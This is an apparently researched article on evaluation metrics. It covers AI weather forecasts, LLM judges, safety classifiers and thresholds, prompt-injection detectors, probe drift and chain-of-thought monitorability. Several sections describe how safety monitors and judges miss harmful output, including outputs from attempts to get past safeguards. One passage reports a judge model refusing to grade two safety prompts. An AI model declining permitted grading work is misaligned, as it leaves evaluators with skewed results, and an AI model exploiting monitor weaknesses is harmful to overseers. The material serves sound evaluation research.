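Newer AI models produce ensembles, so researchers can compare their probabilities with those of the European center's physics-based ensemble. *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models* (Wessel, Spuler and colleagues, 2026) makes this comparison for heat on land in 2022. For heat records forecast three days ahead, WeatherNext 2's Brier score was 24% better than the physics-based ensemble's, and the score of an operational version of GenCast was 21% better.

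Between 39% and 45% of heat records, depending on lead time, were hotter than every forecast in the physics-based ensemble. The range for WeatherNext 2 was 9% to 17%. A standard statistical correction reduced the physics-based ensemble's range to 9% to 16%, so its misses were largely due to poor calibration. However, the correction improved the ensemble's Brier score for records by only 14%, partly because the corrected ensemble predicted records too often.

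Wessel and colleagues argue that earlier studies made AI models look worse by comparing forecasts of the mean with HRES, a single physical run. HRES was above the mean of the physics-based ensemble in more than 80% of record cases, and they attribute this to HRES not shrinking toward the mean. But a run picked at random from the possible outcomes should be above a correct mean only about half the time, even in record cases. HRES probably either ran warmer than the ensemble in these cases or had better information.

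Van Velthoven and colleagues tested four AI ensembles on a coarser grid, using the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) for values beyond the old record. Two days ahead, all four beat the physics-based ensemble, by 18% to 34% for heat records and 34% to 41% for cold records. Three also beat it by 16% to 19% for wind, but GenCast-mini, a small version of GenCast, was 29% worse than the physics-based ensemble.

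About 99% of WeatherNext 2's gain on heat records came from cases where no record fell, mostly because it raised fewer false alarms. Its score on the actual records barely changed, so the gain offers little to someone whose main concern is a missed record. For cold that beat the old record by more than two local standard deviations, WeatherNext 2 did improve on the events themselves, cutting the average penalty from 0.74 °C to 0.38 °C. That result comes from only 203 combinations of place and time, many of them probably part of the same cold spells.

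### The choice of reference data

For most of the planet, forecasts are checked against estimates of the weather rather than thermometer readings. In their main comparison, Zhang and colleagues followed the usual practice: they checked the AI models against ERA5 and checked HRES against its own analysis, the estimate of current weather from which each HRES forecast starts. In a separate test, they checked both HRES and operational AI models against the HRES analysis, and HRES was still more accurate for record-breaking events.

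Van Velthoven and colleagues reran the 2020 comparison on their coarser grid and changed only the reference. The table shows root mean squared errors for forecasts made two days ahead. Both columns cover the same forecasts and the same heat records, which were identified with ERA5.

| Model | Error against ERA5 (°C) | Error against the HRES analysis (°C) |
|---|---|---|
| HRES | 2.27 | 0.87 |
| GraphCast | 1.42 | 1.40 |
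| Pangu-Weather | 1.48 | 1.42 |
| FuXi | 1.42 | 1.49 |

HRES ranks last when scored against ERA5 but first when scored against its own analysis. Scoring each model against its own reference, as Zhang and colleagues do in their main comparison, would mean comparing HRES's 0.87 with GraphCast's 1.42.

The reversal also appears when cases are selected by the forecast, so the forecaster's dilemma doesn't cause it. Where GraphCast and HRES both forecast a heat record, GraphCast had the smaller error against ERA5 (1.07 °C versus 1.31 °C), but HRES had the smaller error against the HRES analysis (0.90 °C versus 1.09 °C). The ranking by F1, which scores yes-or-no forecasts of heat records, also reversed. GraphCast scored 0.47 and HRES 0.29 with ERA5 as the reference, but GraphCast scored 0.40 and HRES 0.53 with the HRES analysis. The case for HRES is stronger for wind, because it had the smallest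 errors on observed wind records whichever reference the researchers used.

Whether an event counts as a record often depends on the reference dataset. Wessel and colleagues counted 622,799 heat records in ERA5 for 2022 and 795,818 in the HRES analysis, but only 317,268 appeared in both. The operational AI ensembles in their study clearly beat the physics-based ensemble when checked against the HRES analysis, but not consistently when checked against ERA5.

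They therefore also used readings from 5,778 weather stations. WeatherNext 2's Brier score for heat records was 10% better than the physics-based ensemble's 72 hours ahead and 19% better 84 hours ahead. But 50% to 52% of the records at these stations were still hotter than every forecast in the AI ensembles. For the physics-based ensemble, the share was 62% to 63%.

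## Language models as judges

Evaluators need a judge to decide whether a proof is sound or a chatbot's reply is dangerous, because no instrument can measure either. They rely on people or, when people cost too much, on another language model. The judge's grades also need checking, and the usual checks are averages, which can hide decisive errors just as other averages can.

### How a model grades and how researchers check it

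A judge model gets a prompt containing the task, the answer to be graded and a rubric that describes what each grade means. It replies in a fixed format that a program can read, sometimes adding an explanation. Some evaluators send the whole rubric at once, while others ask about one criterion at a time so that a good or bad impression on one doesn't affect the grades on the others.

To check the judge, researchers have people grade some of the same answers and measure how well the two sets of grades agree. Besides mean absolute error, they often report correlation, which measures how closely the grades rise and fall together, and percentage agreement, the share of answers with identical grades. Cohen's kappa, which is the same as the Heidke skill score, adjusts that share for the agreement expected by chance.

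Suppose experts grade 100 responses from 0 (a critical failure) to 4 (no problem). They give two 0s, eight 1s, twenty 2s, thirty 3s and forty 4s. Judge A matches the experts except that it gives both critical failures a 3. Judge B gets all the 0s and 1s right but grades everything else one level too low.

| | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation | 0.92 | 0.97 |
| Mean absolute error | 0.06 | 0.90 |
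| Percentage agreement | 98% | 10% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.97 | −0.13 |
| Critical failures recognized | 0 of 2 | 2 of 2 |

Three of the four measures strongly favor Judge A, which would let both critical failures through. Mean absolute error doesn't depend on which responses the errors fall on. Percentage agreement also doesn't account for the size of the errors, so Judge A would still get 98% if it had been off by only one level on the critical failures. Ordinary kappa likewise treats small and large disagreements alike. Weighted kappa can penalize errors by the square of their size, but Judge A still gets 0.91 on this version because two cases in 100 have little influence.

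Judge B has the higher correlation, but for a poor reason. Correlation ignores constant shifts, so Judge B's excess strictness on 90 responses barely lowers it. A judge that was too lenient by a constant amount, and therefore never gave a 0, would have an equally high correlation.

Percentage agreement can also be high while kappa is near zero if one grade is much more common than the rest. If two judges each flag one response in 100, but not the same one, they agree on 98% of responses and have a kappa of −0.01. Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026) found a real case in *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, where six models judged 300 chatbot answers on matters such as finance, each in English and five translations. One judge's safety verdicts agreed across languages 98.67% of the time, but their Krippendorff's alpha, a chance-corrected measure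 similar to kappa, was only 0.09. The judge called almost everything safe, and the low alpha suggests that when it flagged an answer in one language, it usually passed the same answer in another.

### Critical misses in the SimpleAudit study

*When No Benchmark Exists* uses a more direct check, the critical-miss rate. The study is for buyers, such as a Norwegian public agency, who have to compare models before anyone has built a labeled safety test for their language or sector. In its tool, SimpleAudit, an auditor model plays the user over several turns, the target model replies, and a judge model grades the whole conversation from 0 (the most severe failure) to 4.

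The tool converts the mean grade to a score from 0 to 100. It also reports the critical rate, the share of conversations graded 0. A model graded 3 in all 36 conversations would score 75 and have a critical rate of zero. One with twenty-seven 4s and nine 0s would also score 75, but its critical rate would be 25%.

The researchers wanted judges small enough to run on a buyer's own computers and used GPT-5's grades as the reference. They took the cases that GPT-5 rated "critical" or "high" and counted how many the smaller judge rated "low" or "pass". They argue that rank correlation is the wrong test because a judge can rank models correctly while grading critical cases as minor or acceptable.

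| Judge | Critical-miss rate |
|---|---|
| Smallest, 4 billion parameters | 44% |
| Two larger local judges, 35 and 122 billion parameters | about 10% |
| GPT-5 grading the same conversations again | 4% |

They rejected the smallest judge and another with 9 billion parameters, but considered the two larger ones good enough. Given the 4% for GPT-5, part of the larger judges' miss rate may be random variation between runs. A 10% miss rate may do little harm when comparing two models, if the judge misses a similar share of each model's failures, but it is a serious problem if the judge is the only safeguard on individual conversations.

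The critical-miss rate also leaves out smaller errors. A judge that graded every 0 as a 1 would have no critical misses, since a 1 still counts as severe, but it would give every model a critical rate of zero. An evaluator who acts only on 0s therefore needs to know how many true 0s the judge grades as 0.

### When the safer model depends on the measure

The study then compared two model families, Borealis and Gemma 3, to illustrate how an agency might choose between them. Each model went through 36 Norwegian scenarios ten times, with the 122-billion-parameter model as both auditor and judge. The table shows Borealis's figure minus Gemma's, in percentage points, for the largest versions, which have 27 billion parameters. A positive difference in score or a negative difference in critical rate favors Borealis.

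| Scenarios | Mean score | Critical rate |
|---|---|---|
| All 36 | +6.0 | −7.5 |
| Healthcare | +8.2 | −9.0 |
| Public sector | +8.2 | −12.0 |
| Safety | +5.0 | −11.2 |
| Language | +1.6 | +3.8 |

Borealis did better than Gemma on both measures overall. On the Language scenarios, it had the better mean score but more critical failures, so an agency that cared mostly about those scenarios would choose Borealis by mean score and Gemma by critical failure rate.

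The evidence for this reversal is weak. The published percentages imply eight Language scenarios, so the 3.8-point difference amounts to three extra critical failures in 80 conversations. The overall difference is larger. Borealis had 55 critical failures and Gemma had 82, in 360 conversations each.

Borealis had a mean score of only 43.7 out of 100, and 15.3% of its conversations were critical failures, so neither measure shows that it is safe enough to use. The researchers describe the results as material for expert review and recommend reporting scores, critical failure rates and their uncertainty together instead of a single ranking.

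### Judges that pass flawed proofs

SimpleAudit compares judges with another model, while *QEDBENCH* (Gonzalez, Bavandpour and colleagues, 2026) compares them with people. Five models tried to prove 272 university-level mathematical statements, producing more than 1,300 proofs. Forty-eight experts spent over 1,000 hours grading them, with two for each problem where possible and a third to settle disagreements. Seven language models then graded the same proofs.

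The possible grades were 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75, 0.9 and 1, and a proof passed with 0.9 or more. A grade of 0.9 meant a small oversight, while 0.75 meant a small but real error. The experts passed 67.7% of the proofs.

| Judge | Proofs passed | Experts' rejects that the judge passed | Experts' passes that the judge rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 74.1% | 38.0% | about 9% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 72.2% | 39.6% | 12.3% |
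| Llama 4 Maverick | 90.2% | 74.8% | about 2% |

(The two approximate figures follow from the others.)

GPT-5.2 Pro's grades correlated at 0.69 with the experts' and had a mean absolute error of 0.13. Grading a proof 0.15 too high, only slightly more than that average error, is enough to turn a 0.75 into a pass. The experts had rejected about one in six of the proofs the model passed.

DeepSeek-V3's overall pass rate was the closest to the experts', but only because its errors partly canceled out. For every 100 proofs, it passed about 13 that the experts had rejected and rejected about 8 that they had passed. It made the wrong decision on 21 proofs in every 100, but its pass rate differed from the experts' by less than five percentage points.

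Gonzalez and colleagues asked the judges only for pass or fail, to test whether the six-level scale caused the leniency. They report, without giving figures, that the lenient judges still accepted many proofs that the experts had rejected. When judges also wrote a critique, they often identified a substantial flaw but passed the proof anyway. Giving GPT-5.2 Pro a stricter rubric that penalized the use of advanced theorems without proof changed its correlation with the experts only from 0.69 to 0.67.

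Average leniency also varied by subject. Llama 4 Maverick's grades in combinatorics were 0.36 too high on average, while DeepSeek-V3's in complex analysis were 0.14 too low. In complex analysis, the experts often accepted answers that left out routine steps, but the judges required those steps. The judges in this study date from 2025. Newer models may do better, but a user would have to check directly how often they pass incorrect answers.

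### Errors that judges share

Judges can also be too strict. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) compared automated judges with human raters on 5,003 judgments from seven public benchmarks. The judges were inexpensive language models from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek, along with Jev, the model described earlier that answers questions with probabilities. Jev answered in two formats, each counted as a separate judge, for a total of five. Seven of the nine sets of judgments used graded levels instead of yes or no. Comparing each judge's average grade with the human average on those seven sets gave 35 comparisons, and the judge's average was lower in 31 of them.

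A consistent downward shift in grades can have large effects at a cutoff, even if not every grade is too low. In a set of essays by English learners, human raters put 36.3% of the grades in the top two levels. None of the five judges put more than 4.2% there, so a course relying on their grades to admit only students at those levels would have turned almost everyone away.

The human raters may have followed conventions that the judges' instructions left out. Rao and Callison-Burch consider this explanation exploratory because they arrived at it after inspecting the errors. If it is right, better instructions or a correction to the grades might help. The shift isn't universal. Perplexity's Decider, a model they added later, gave lower average grades than the human raters on only four of the seven sets. In one answer format, it matched the essay labels about as often as human raters matched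 one another.

Agreement between judges is also weaker evidence that they are right when they share errors. On all seven sets, the judges agreed more with one another than with the human labels. Rao and Callison-Burch checked how the three language models had graded the 84 cases in which Jev made its most confident errors. In 242 of 252 verdicts (96%), the language model had given the same wrong grade as Jev. If their errors had been independent, the share would have been about 50%. Taking the median grade of several judges did not clearly beat the most accurate single judge.

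SimpleAudit's critical-miss rates are weaker evidence because GPT-5 supplied the reference grades, so severe failures that GPT-5 overlooked aren't counted. If smaller judges tend to overlook the same failures, their true miss rates could be well above 10%.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared the verdicts of four judges of harmful output with more than 6,600 human labels. The judges had agreed well with people in earlier tests, but their accuracy often fell close to chance when the outputs came from different models or from attempts to get past safeguards. On some kinds of request, the judges were nearly unanimous but consistently wrong.

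These results look worse than they would in ordinary use because people labeled only outputs that another judge had already flagged as harmful, which left out most of the obviously harmless ones. The sample also left out harmful outputs that the first judge missed, so the results don't measure how often other judges miss them too.

Automated judges that agree with people on one quality may not agree with them on another, even within the same conversations. *LLM-as-a-Judge for Voice-Agent Evaluation* (Singh, Purwar and Srivastava, 2026) compared human and automated grades for a voice assistant. In telecom calls, people and judges gave similar average scores for how efficiently the assistant used its turns, but on two safety measures the human averages were three to six times as high as the judges'. The study compared only averages, so it doesn't show how often people and judges agreed on individual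 calls.

### Grades that are missing from the average

A judge can also refuse to give a grade. In *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2*, Menezes, Cardoso and Porto (2026) used Claude to grade answers from six models, including Manacá, their own Portuguese-language model. The test had six safety prompts, and Claude refused to grade any model's answer to two of them, whatever the answer was. The API returned each refusal as a normal response, not an error, and the evaluation software averaged the other four grades. The team then found the same problem in all eight of the project's earlier reports that used this test.

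On the four remaining prompts, Manacá averaged 9.00 out of 10 and a rival, Tucano2-qwen, averaged 9.75. Each missing grade could have been anything from 1 to 10, so Manacá's average over all six prompts could have been anywhere from 6.3 to 9.3, and Tucano2-qwen's from 6.8 to 9.8. The published averages therefore don't show which model did better.

A much larger test, of 218 harmful requests, reversed the order. Manacá refused 97.2% of them and Tucano2-qwen refused 70.6%. The tests measure different things, since the judge graded answer quality and the larger test counted refusals. But the judge graded only four prompts, which is too few to cast doubt on a difference that large.

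Missing grades do more damage when they aren't random. A judge is probably most likely to refuse the most sensitive prompts, which are often the ones a safety test most needs to cover. Menezes and colleagues now report how often the judge refused and list the number of graded items beside each average.

### When averages remain usable

A judge's average can still be useful for comparing systems. The two larger judges in the SimpleAudit study often gave different grades from GPT-5, but usually by only one level, and they seldom disagreed with it about whether a case was critical. If a judge grades two models one level too strictly, each loses 25 points and the difference between them stays the same, provided neither has grades at the bottom of the scale.

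The researchers tested this kind of comparison on models whose relative safety they knew, using ordinary models and versions of the same models with the ability to refuse requests removed. With either of the larger judges, the ordinary model scored higher in at least 89% of random pairs of runs, one from each version, and in nearly all pairs in most setups. Ten runs were enough to make scores stable to within about one point. Borealis led Gemma by 6 to 14 points at the three larger sizes, so random variation between runs is unlikely to explain its lead.

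The choice of auditor affected these comparisons more than the choice of judge. A weak auditor didn't press the models hard enough to expose their failures. GPT-5 pressed so hard that even the ordinary models all got similarly low scores. Two scores are therefore comparable only if the same auditor conducted both sets of conversations.

The judge's errors must also affect both systems about equally, and an evaluator can't assume they do. Gonzalez and colleagues found that Llama 4 Maverick and another judge, Qwen 2.5 Max, tended to give higher grades to proofs with denser mathematical notation. The correlations were weak (about 0.16 and 0.17), and GPT-5.2 Pro showed no such tendency. Still, with either of the first two judges, a model might gain a few points on a rival by using more notation, even if its proofs were no better.

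## Safety classifiers at the threshold where they are used

Evaluators usually run a judge after a model has answered, but a safety classifier has to return a result while someone is waiting. The operator runs it at one threshold, so users experience only the hit rate and false positive rate at that threshold. Published results often describe a different threshold or an average over all thresholds.

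### From a score to a block

Many safety classifiers are language models that answer either "safe" or "unsafe". The score is the probability the model gives "unsafe" divided by the total probability it gives the two words. If "unsafe" has a probability of 0.72 and "safe" has 0.18, the score is 0.72/0.90, or 0.8. If the score reaches the threshold, the system may block the request, send it to a slower check or a human reviewer, or only log it.

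An operator who wants few false alarms can set the threshold from data instead of using the common default of 0.5. The operator runs the classifier on a collection of harmless requests and chooses the threshold that only 1% of them reach. The share of harmful requests that reach the same threshold is the recall at a 1% false positive rate. (The 1% limit is a convention, and the costs of misses and false alarms may justify a different one.)

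With 1,000 harmless requests, this threshold is the tenth-highest score, so it depends on a few cases. Even if later traffic is exactly like the sample, the actual false positive rate could easily be between 0.5% and 1.7%.

### ROC curves and the area under them

A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots a classifier's hit rate against its false positive rate at every threshold. Suppose two harmful requests score 0.9 and 0.6, and three harmless ones score 0.7, 0.3 and 0.1. At a threshold of 0.8, the classifier catches one harmful request and flags no harmless ones. At 0.65, it still catches only one and also flags a harmless request. At 0.5, it catches both harmful requests and flags the same harmless one.

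The area under this curve is 5/6, or about 0.83. The area equals the chance that a randomly chosen harmful request scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, with ties counting as half. The example has six pairs of one harmful and one harmless request, and the harmful request scores higher in five of them. Random guessing gives an area of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

Two classifiers with the same area under the ROC curve can perform very differently at low false positive rates. Suppose classifier A ranks 60% of harmful requests above every harmless one but doesn't separate the other 40% from harmless requests. Classifier B ranks 60% of harmless requests below every harmful one but doesn't separate the other 40% from harmful requests. Both have an area of 0.80.

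| False positive rate | Recall, A | Recall, B |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 60.0% | 0.25% |
| 1% | 60.4% | 2.5% |
| 10% | 64% | 25% |
| 40% | 76% | 100% |

At a 1% false positive rate, A catches 24 times as many harmful requests as B. B is better above a false positive rate of about 29%, so it could serve as a first filter that uses little compute and must miss almost nothing. At its best threshold, each classifier has a Peirce skill score of 0.60, so this measure doesn't distinguish them either. The score at that threshold is the curve's greatest height above the diagonal line that represents guessing.

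### When almost every request is harmless

Suppose 1 request in 10,000 is harmful, and a classifier has a hit rate of 90% and a false positive rate of 1%. Out of a million requests, 100 are harmful, and the classifier flags 90 of them. It also flags 1% of the 999,900 harmless requests, or 9,999. Only 90 of the 10,089 flags are right, so its precision is 0.9%. On a test set where half the requests were harmful, the same classifier would have a precision of 99%.

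For half of the flags to be right at the same hit rate, the false positive rate would have to fall to about 0.009%, or one false alarm in 11,000 harmless requests. To show that a classifier is this accurate, a tester would need about 33,000 harmless requests with no false alarms, by the surgeons' rule of dividing 3 by the number of cases.

Whether a precision of 0.9% is acceptable depends on what happens after a flag. If a flag only triggers a slower automated check, that check examines about 1% of traffic, which may be practical. If a flag blocks the request, the system rejects about 111 legitimate requests for each harmful one it stops.

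Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer*, studied models that predict whether an AI agent's actions will break safety rules. Some had fairly high accuracy but missed many of the risky actions, while some less accurate models had steadier recall as they predicted further ahead.

### Reasoning raises accuracy but can lower recall

Some developers let a classifier reason in writing before it decides, which often improves its accuracy. *Reasoning's Razor* (Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues, 2025), a study from Apple, tested whether reasoning also helps at low false positive rates. The study used nine test sets for safety detection, in which a model decides whether a prompt or reply is unsafe, and six for hallucination detection, in which it decides whether an answer is faithful to the documents supplied with it.

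Eight of the models, including versions of Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 and three models built to reason, such as QwQ-32B, had no special training for either task. The researchers also trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model for safety detection and tested two Lynx models that others had trained to detect hallucinations. Every model classified the same items with and without reasoning. The results for the trained safety classifier, averaged over the nine test sets, were as follows.

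| | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy at a threshold of 0.5 | 76.9% | 80.6% |
| Area under the ROC curve | 0.884 | 0.855 |
| Recall at a 5% false positive rate | 62.6% | 46.0% |
| Recall at a 1% false positive rate | 40.0% | 13.8% |
| Recall at a 0.1% false positive rate | 19.8% | 3.7% |

With reasoning, the classifier's accuracy rose by 3.7 percentage points, but its recall at a 1% false positive rate fell by about two thirds. The classifier reached the higher accuracy at a threshold where it flagged 15.3% of harmless text, far more than most operators would accept.

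Similarly, on safety detection, reasoning raised average accuracy for six of the eight models without special training but lowered average recall at a 1% false positive rate for all eight. QwQ-32B's accuracy barely changed, while its recall fell from 31.7% to 8.1%.

Chegini and colleagues say the loss occurs because reasoning pushes the classifier's confidence toward 0 or 1. They stopped the reasoning after each word or word fragment and recorded the probability of "unsafe". For one harmless prompt, it rose from 9% to 99% as the model reasoned toward the wrong answer. The average probability across many false alarms also climbed steadily toward 100%. Without reasoning, more scores were between 0.3 and 0.7, and wrong answers tended to have less extreme scores than right ones.

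Reasoning moves some harmless items to the very top of the score range, among the clearest harmful ones. A threshold that keeps the false positive rate at 1% has to be above nearly all of these harmless items, which leaves most harmful items below it too. Extreme scores alone would not cause this, because if reasoning pushed every score outward by the same rule, the order of the items and the ROC curve would stay the same. At a threshold of 0.5, the trained safety classifier flagged 76.9% of harmful text and 15.3% of harmless text. If its scores had not helped separate the correct flags from the false ones, recall at a 1% false positive rate would have been about 5%. The actual recall was 13.8%, which is not much better.

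Reasoning can help when it produces few false alarms. On a set of questions about COVID-19, QwQ-32B with reasoning wrongly flagged only 2.4% of faithful answers at a threshold of 0.5. At a 1% false positive rate, its recall was 70.6% with reasoning and 26.6% without.

### Combining both modes

A partial remedy is to run the classifier with and without reasoning and average the two scores. On the COVID-19 questions, this raised QwQ-32B's recall at a 1% false positive rate to 79.2%, higher than either mode alone. Harmless items that score very high with reasoning often score moderately without it, so averaging can move them back below the threshold.

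The gains were less consistent on safety detection. For the five general models without built-in reasoning, recall at a 1% false positive rate was as follows.

| Model | With reasoning | Without reasoning | Average of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 1B | 3.5% | 21.7% | 20.0% |
| Llama 3 8B | 29.5% | 31.8% | 31.9% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 21.7% | 33.5% | 34.3% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 30.4% | 32.6% | 33.9% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 24.1% | 36.1% | 33.0% |

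Averaging beat reasoning alone for every model, but it beat no reasoning by at most 1.3 points and did worse than no reasoning for two models. An operator who cares only about this threshold could therefore skip reasoning and avoid the extra computation. Averaging makes more sense for an operator who also wants the higher accuracy that reasoning often gives at looser thresholds.

Chegini and colleagues also told models to answer "unsafe" only if they were at least 90% certain. On one set of chatbot prompts, this raised QwQ-32B's recall with reasoning from 21.5% to 40.1%, but models generally still did better without reasoning. Asking a model to state its confidence as a number from 0 to 100 worked poorly. Without reasoning, QwQ-32B's recall at a 1% false positive rate was 10.0% with stated confidence and 30.6% with word probabilities, even though the two scores ranked items similarly. The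 researchers suggest that models use too few distinct numbers to allow a precise threshold.

These figures come from open models of 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may reason more reliably. The study also set a separate threshold for each test set, using the test data itself. An operator has to choose one threshold in advance for mixed traffic, so recall in practice could be quite different.

### Detectors of prompt injection

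Prompt injection is text that tries to override an AI system's instructions. In *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent*, Akinrele and Gowda (2026) compared detectors at false positive rates of 1%, 5% and 10%. The detectors ranged from a simple model that counts words and word pairs to two fine-tuned language models, RoBERTa and DeBERTa. They trained each detector on three random selections of prompts and averaged the results.

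In one test that used harmless prompts containing suspicious-looking words, the word-count model had the larger area under the ROC curve, but DeBERTa caught more injections at the strictest limit.

| | Word-count model | DeBERTa |
|---|---|---|
| Area under the ROC curve | 0.92 | 0.88 |
| Recall at a 1% false positive rate | 23% | 35% |
| Recall at a 5% false positive rate | 54% | 60% |
| Recall at a 10% false positive rate | 75% | 64% |

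DeBERTa's lead is uncertain because its recall at 1% had a standard deviation of 19 percentage points across the three training runs. LLM Guard, a commercial-style detector that the researchers tested without retraining, caught none of the injections at 1% on this test. But on a larger test with ordinary harmless prompts, it had the highest recall at 1% of the detectors compared, while the best of the researchers' own detectors caught only 12%.

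A test also needs enough harmless prompts to measure a 1% false positive rate. The test set most similar to the training data had only 40, and a single false alarm would give a rate of 2.5%, so "recall at 1%" on that test means recall with no false alarms. DeBERTa scored 74% and RoBERTa 55%, but one unusual harmless prompt could change either figure a lot.

Akinrele and Gowda suspect that poor calibration explains why some detectors rank prompts well overall but fail at strict limits. They suggest rescaling the scores, for example with temperature scaling, which makes all of a model's probabilities more or less extreme. That can make a threshold chosen in advance more reliable, but it keeps the prompts in the same order, so it can't raise recall at a given false positive rate.

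### Thresholds that drift after an update

A threshold that gives a 1% false positive rate today may give a different rate after a model update. Shire and Kim (2026) tested this in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, using probes, which are simple classifiers that read a language model's internal activity. They trained each probe to recognize harmful prompts and set its threshold to flag 1% of harmless ones. They then replaced the language model with an updated version and kept the probe and threshold the same.

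The false positive rate at least doubled in ten of 18 comparisons across 16 public updates, and fell by more than half in one. The largest rise, from 1.01% to 15.12%, followed the update of Mistral 7B from its base version to the version trained to follow instructions. The area under the ROC curve fell only from 0.917 to 0.911. The hit rate rose from 40% to 79%, so the probe had moved to a much looser operating point on nearly the same curve.

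The opposite happened when Mistral 7B Instruct went from version 0.1 to 0.2. The probe's hit rate fell from 74% to 37%, and its false positive rate fell by about 95%. The area under the curve again barely changed, from 0.978 to 0.973. An operator who monitored only the area would not have noticed that the probe now missed more than half of the harmful prompts.

This can happen because the area depends only on the order of the scores. Suppose the scores of harmless prompts are normally distributed and 1% of them reach the threshold. If an update raises every score by 1.3 standard deviations, the order stays the same, but 15% of harmless prompts reach the threshold. In the real updates, the spread of the scores often changed too. Shire and Kim made 63 comparisons on the second of two groups of updates, reading the probes at several layers of each model. Changes in the average alone accounted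 for the new false positive rate to within a factor of 1.5 in 73% of the comparisons, and changes in the average and spread together did so in 90%.

An operator who has kept the harmless prompts can correct the false positive rate by running them through the updated model and choosing a new threshold. Shire and Kim did this with 1,000 prompts in nine comparisons, and in all nine the rate returned to within about 2% of its target on average. The method requires no new labels, but the stored prompts must resemble the traffic the probe will monitor. It also may not restore the original hit rate. After the largest rise in the false positive rate, the new threshold left the hit rate at 35%, down from 40% originally.

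It is less clear how often routine updates cause such drift. Eight of the ten large rises were in the first group, where most updates turned a base model into one that follows instructions, a bigger change than an operator would usually make to a running system. Among the five updates in the main set from one released version to the next, the false positive rate at least doubled in two and fell by more than half in one. For one of the two rises, the prompt format also changed. The study covered only probes, on models with at most 9 billion parameters. A separate classifier that reads only the user's text would not drift when the main model changes, but it could drift if it were updated or if users began sending different requests.

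### The geometric mean and F1

Another comparison problem arises when the models being monitored misbehave at different rates. A monitor can read a model's written reasoning, or chain of thought, for signs of misbehavior, and researchers may want to know which model is easiest to monitor. *CoT monitorability*, a blog post about a 2025 proposal by Guan and colleagues, argues for the geometric mean instead of F1:

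geometric mean = √[hit rate × (1 − false positive rate)]

The second factor is the share of harmless cases that the monitor doesn't flag. Each factor describes only one class of cases, so the result doesn't depend on the base rate. F1 and the equivalent threat score both change with the base rate.

In the post's example, five models misbehave in 90%, 50%, 20%, 5% and 1% of cases, and the same monitor catches 99% of each model's misbehavior and correctly passes 99% of its good behavior. The geometric mean of these two rates is 0.99 for all five models, but F1 falls from 0.99 for the worst-behaved model to 0.66 for the best-behaved. (The post gives 0.33 for the last figure, but its formula gives 0.66.) Someone comparing F1 scores would conclude that the best-behaved model was the hardest to monitor. A monitor that flags everything also gets a geometric mean of zero, but it can get a high F1.

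The geometric mean mainly hides information about false alarms. In the earlier example with 1 harmful request in 10,000, the classifier's geometric mean is 0.944. Cutting its false positive rate from 1% to 0.01% would raise precision from 0.9% to 47%, but would raise the geometric mean only to 0.949. At that operating point, one miss lowers the geometric mean as much as about 11,000 false alarms do.

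The geometric mean also hides the balance between the two rates. The post notes that a monitor that catches 64% of misbehavior with no false alarms scores 0.8, and so does one that catches 80% but wrongly flags 20% of good behavior. The first misses 36% of misbehavior and the second 20%, a difference that could matter a great deal.

The post acknowledges that other combinations of the two rates would also remove the effect of the base rate. One is Peirce's score, which has the advantage of being equitable, meaning that all random guessing scores zero. A monitor that flags cases by coin toss has a Peirce score of zero but a geometric mean of 0.5.

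No formula can remove every effect of the base rate. A model that misbehaves rarely may do so in subtler ways, which would lower the monitor's hit rate. The hit rate would also be harder to estimate, because 1,000 runs of the model that misbehaves 1% of the time would include only about ten cases of misbehavior.

### The case for the area under the curve

The area under the ROC curve is still useful when nobody knows where users will set the threshold. A developer may sell the same classifier to a children's app and a security company, which will accept very different false positive rates. A badly chosen threshold that the user could easily correct doesn't lower the area. The area also doesn't depend on the base rate. Because it compares every harmful case with every harmless one, it is usually more stable on a small test than recall at a 1% false positive rate.

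The area under the ROC curve counts all false positive rates equally, from 0% to 100%. The part of the curve below 1% can contribute at most 0.01 to the area, even though an operator may never use any other part. Chegini and colleagues plot the false positive rate on a logarithmic scale, which makes this part visible.

The results show how often the area under the curve leads to the wrong choice. On hallucination detection, average recall at a 1% false positive rate was higher without reasoning for all ten models, but the average area was larger with reasoning for seven of them. For the smaller Lynx model, reasoning raised the area from 0.843 to 0.876 but lowered recall from 46% to 35%. On safety detection, the area was a better guide, agreeing with recall at a 1% false positive rate for seven of the nine models.

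## Repairing a score with severity weights, vetoes and separate failure rates

Evaluators who know that an average can hide a dangerous error usually keep the average and repair it. They give severe errors more weight, fail any answer that contains one, score the worst of several attempts, send doubtful cases to a person, or report severe failures separately. Whichever repair they use, a model should not score well by always responding the same way, such as by saying nothing. Many small successes should not outweigh one severe error, and noise in the judge's ratings should not decide the result. Ideally, the score would also reflect errors that nobody thought to list. Much of the recent evidence comes from medicine, where doctors can say which errors could injure a patient.

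### Severity weights and buying back an error

A rubric with severity weights adds points for each thing a good answer should contain and subtracts points for harmful content. OpenAI's HealthBench, a set of health conversations, uses criteria that clinicians wrote for each conversation. Yan, Song and colleagues (2026), in *LiveMedBench*, had a language model write the criteria instead, based on advice from verified doctors in online medical communities. The weights run from −10 to +10, and the extremes mark life-critical details. A judge model decides which criteria an answer meets, and the score for the case is

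score = (sum of the weights of all criteria met)/(sum of the positive weights)

A result below 0 counts as 0. Suppose a case's positive criteria total 30 points, and each piece of life-threatening advice subtracts 10.

| Answer | Points earned | Penalty | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete, with one lethal dose | 30 | −10 | 0.67 |
| Shorter and safe | 18 | 0 | 0.60 |
| Poor, with one lethal dose | 8 | −10 | 0 |
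| Poor, with three dangerous errors | 8 | −30 | 0 |

The complete answer contains a lethal dose but still scores higher than the safe answer, because its good advice on other matters makes up for the penalty. The penalty would have to exceed 12 to reverse their order. A penalty of 30 would give every answer with a lethal dose a score of 0, which amounts to a veto.

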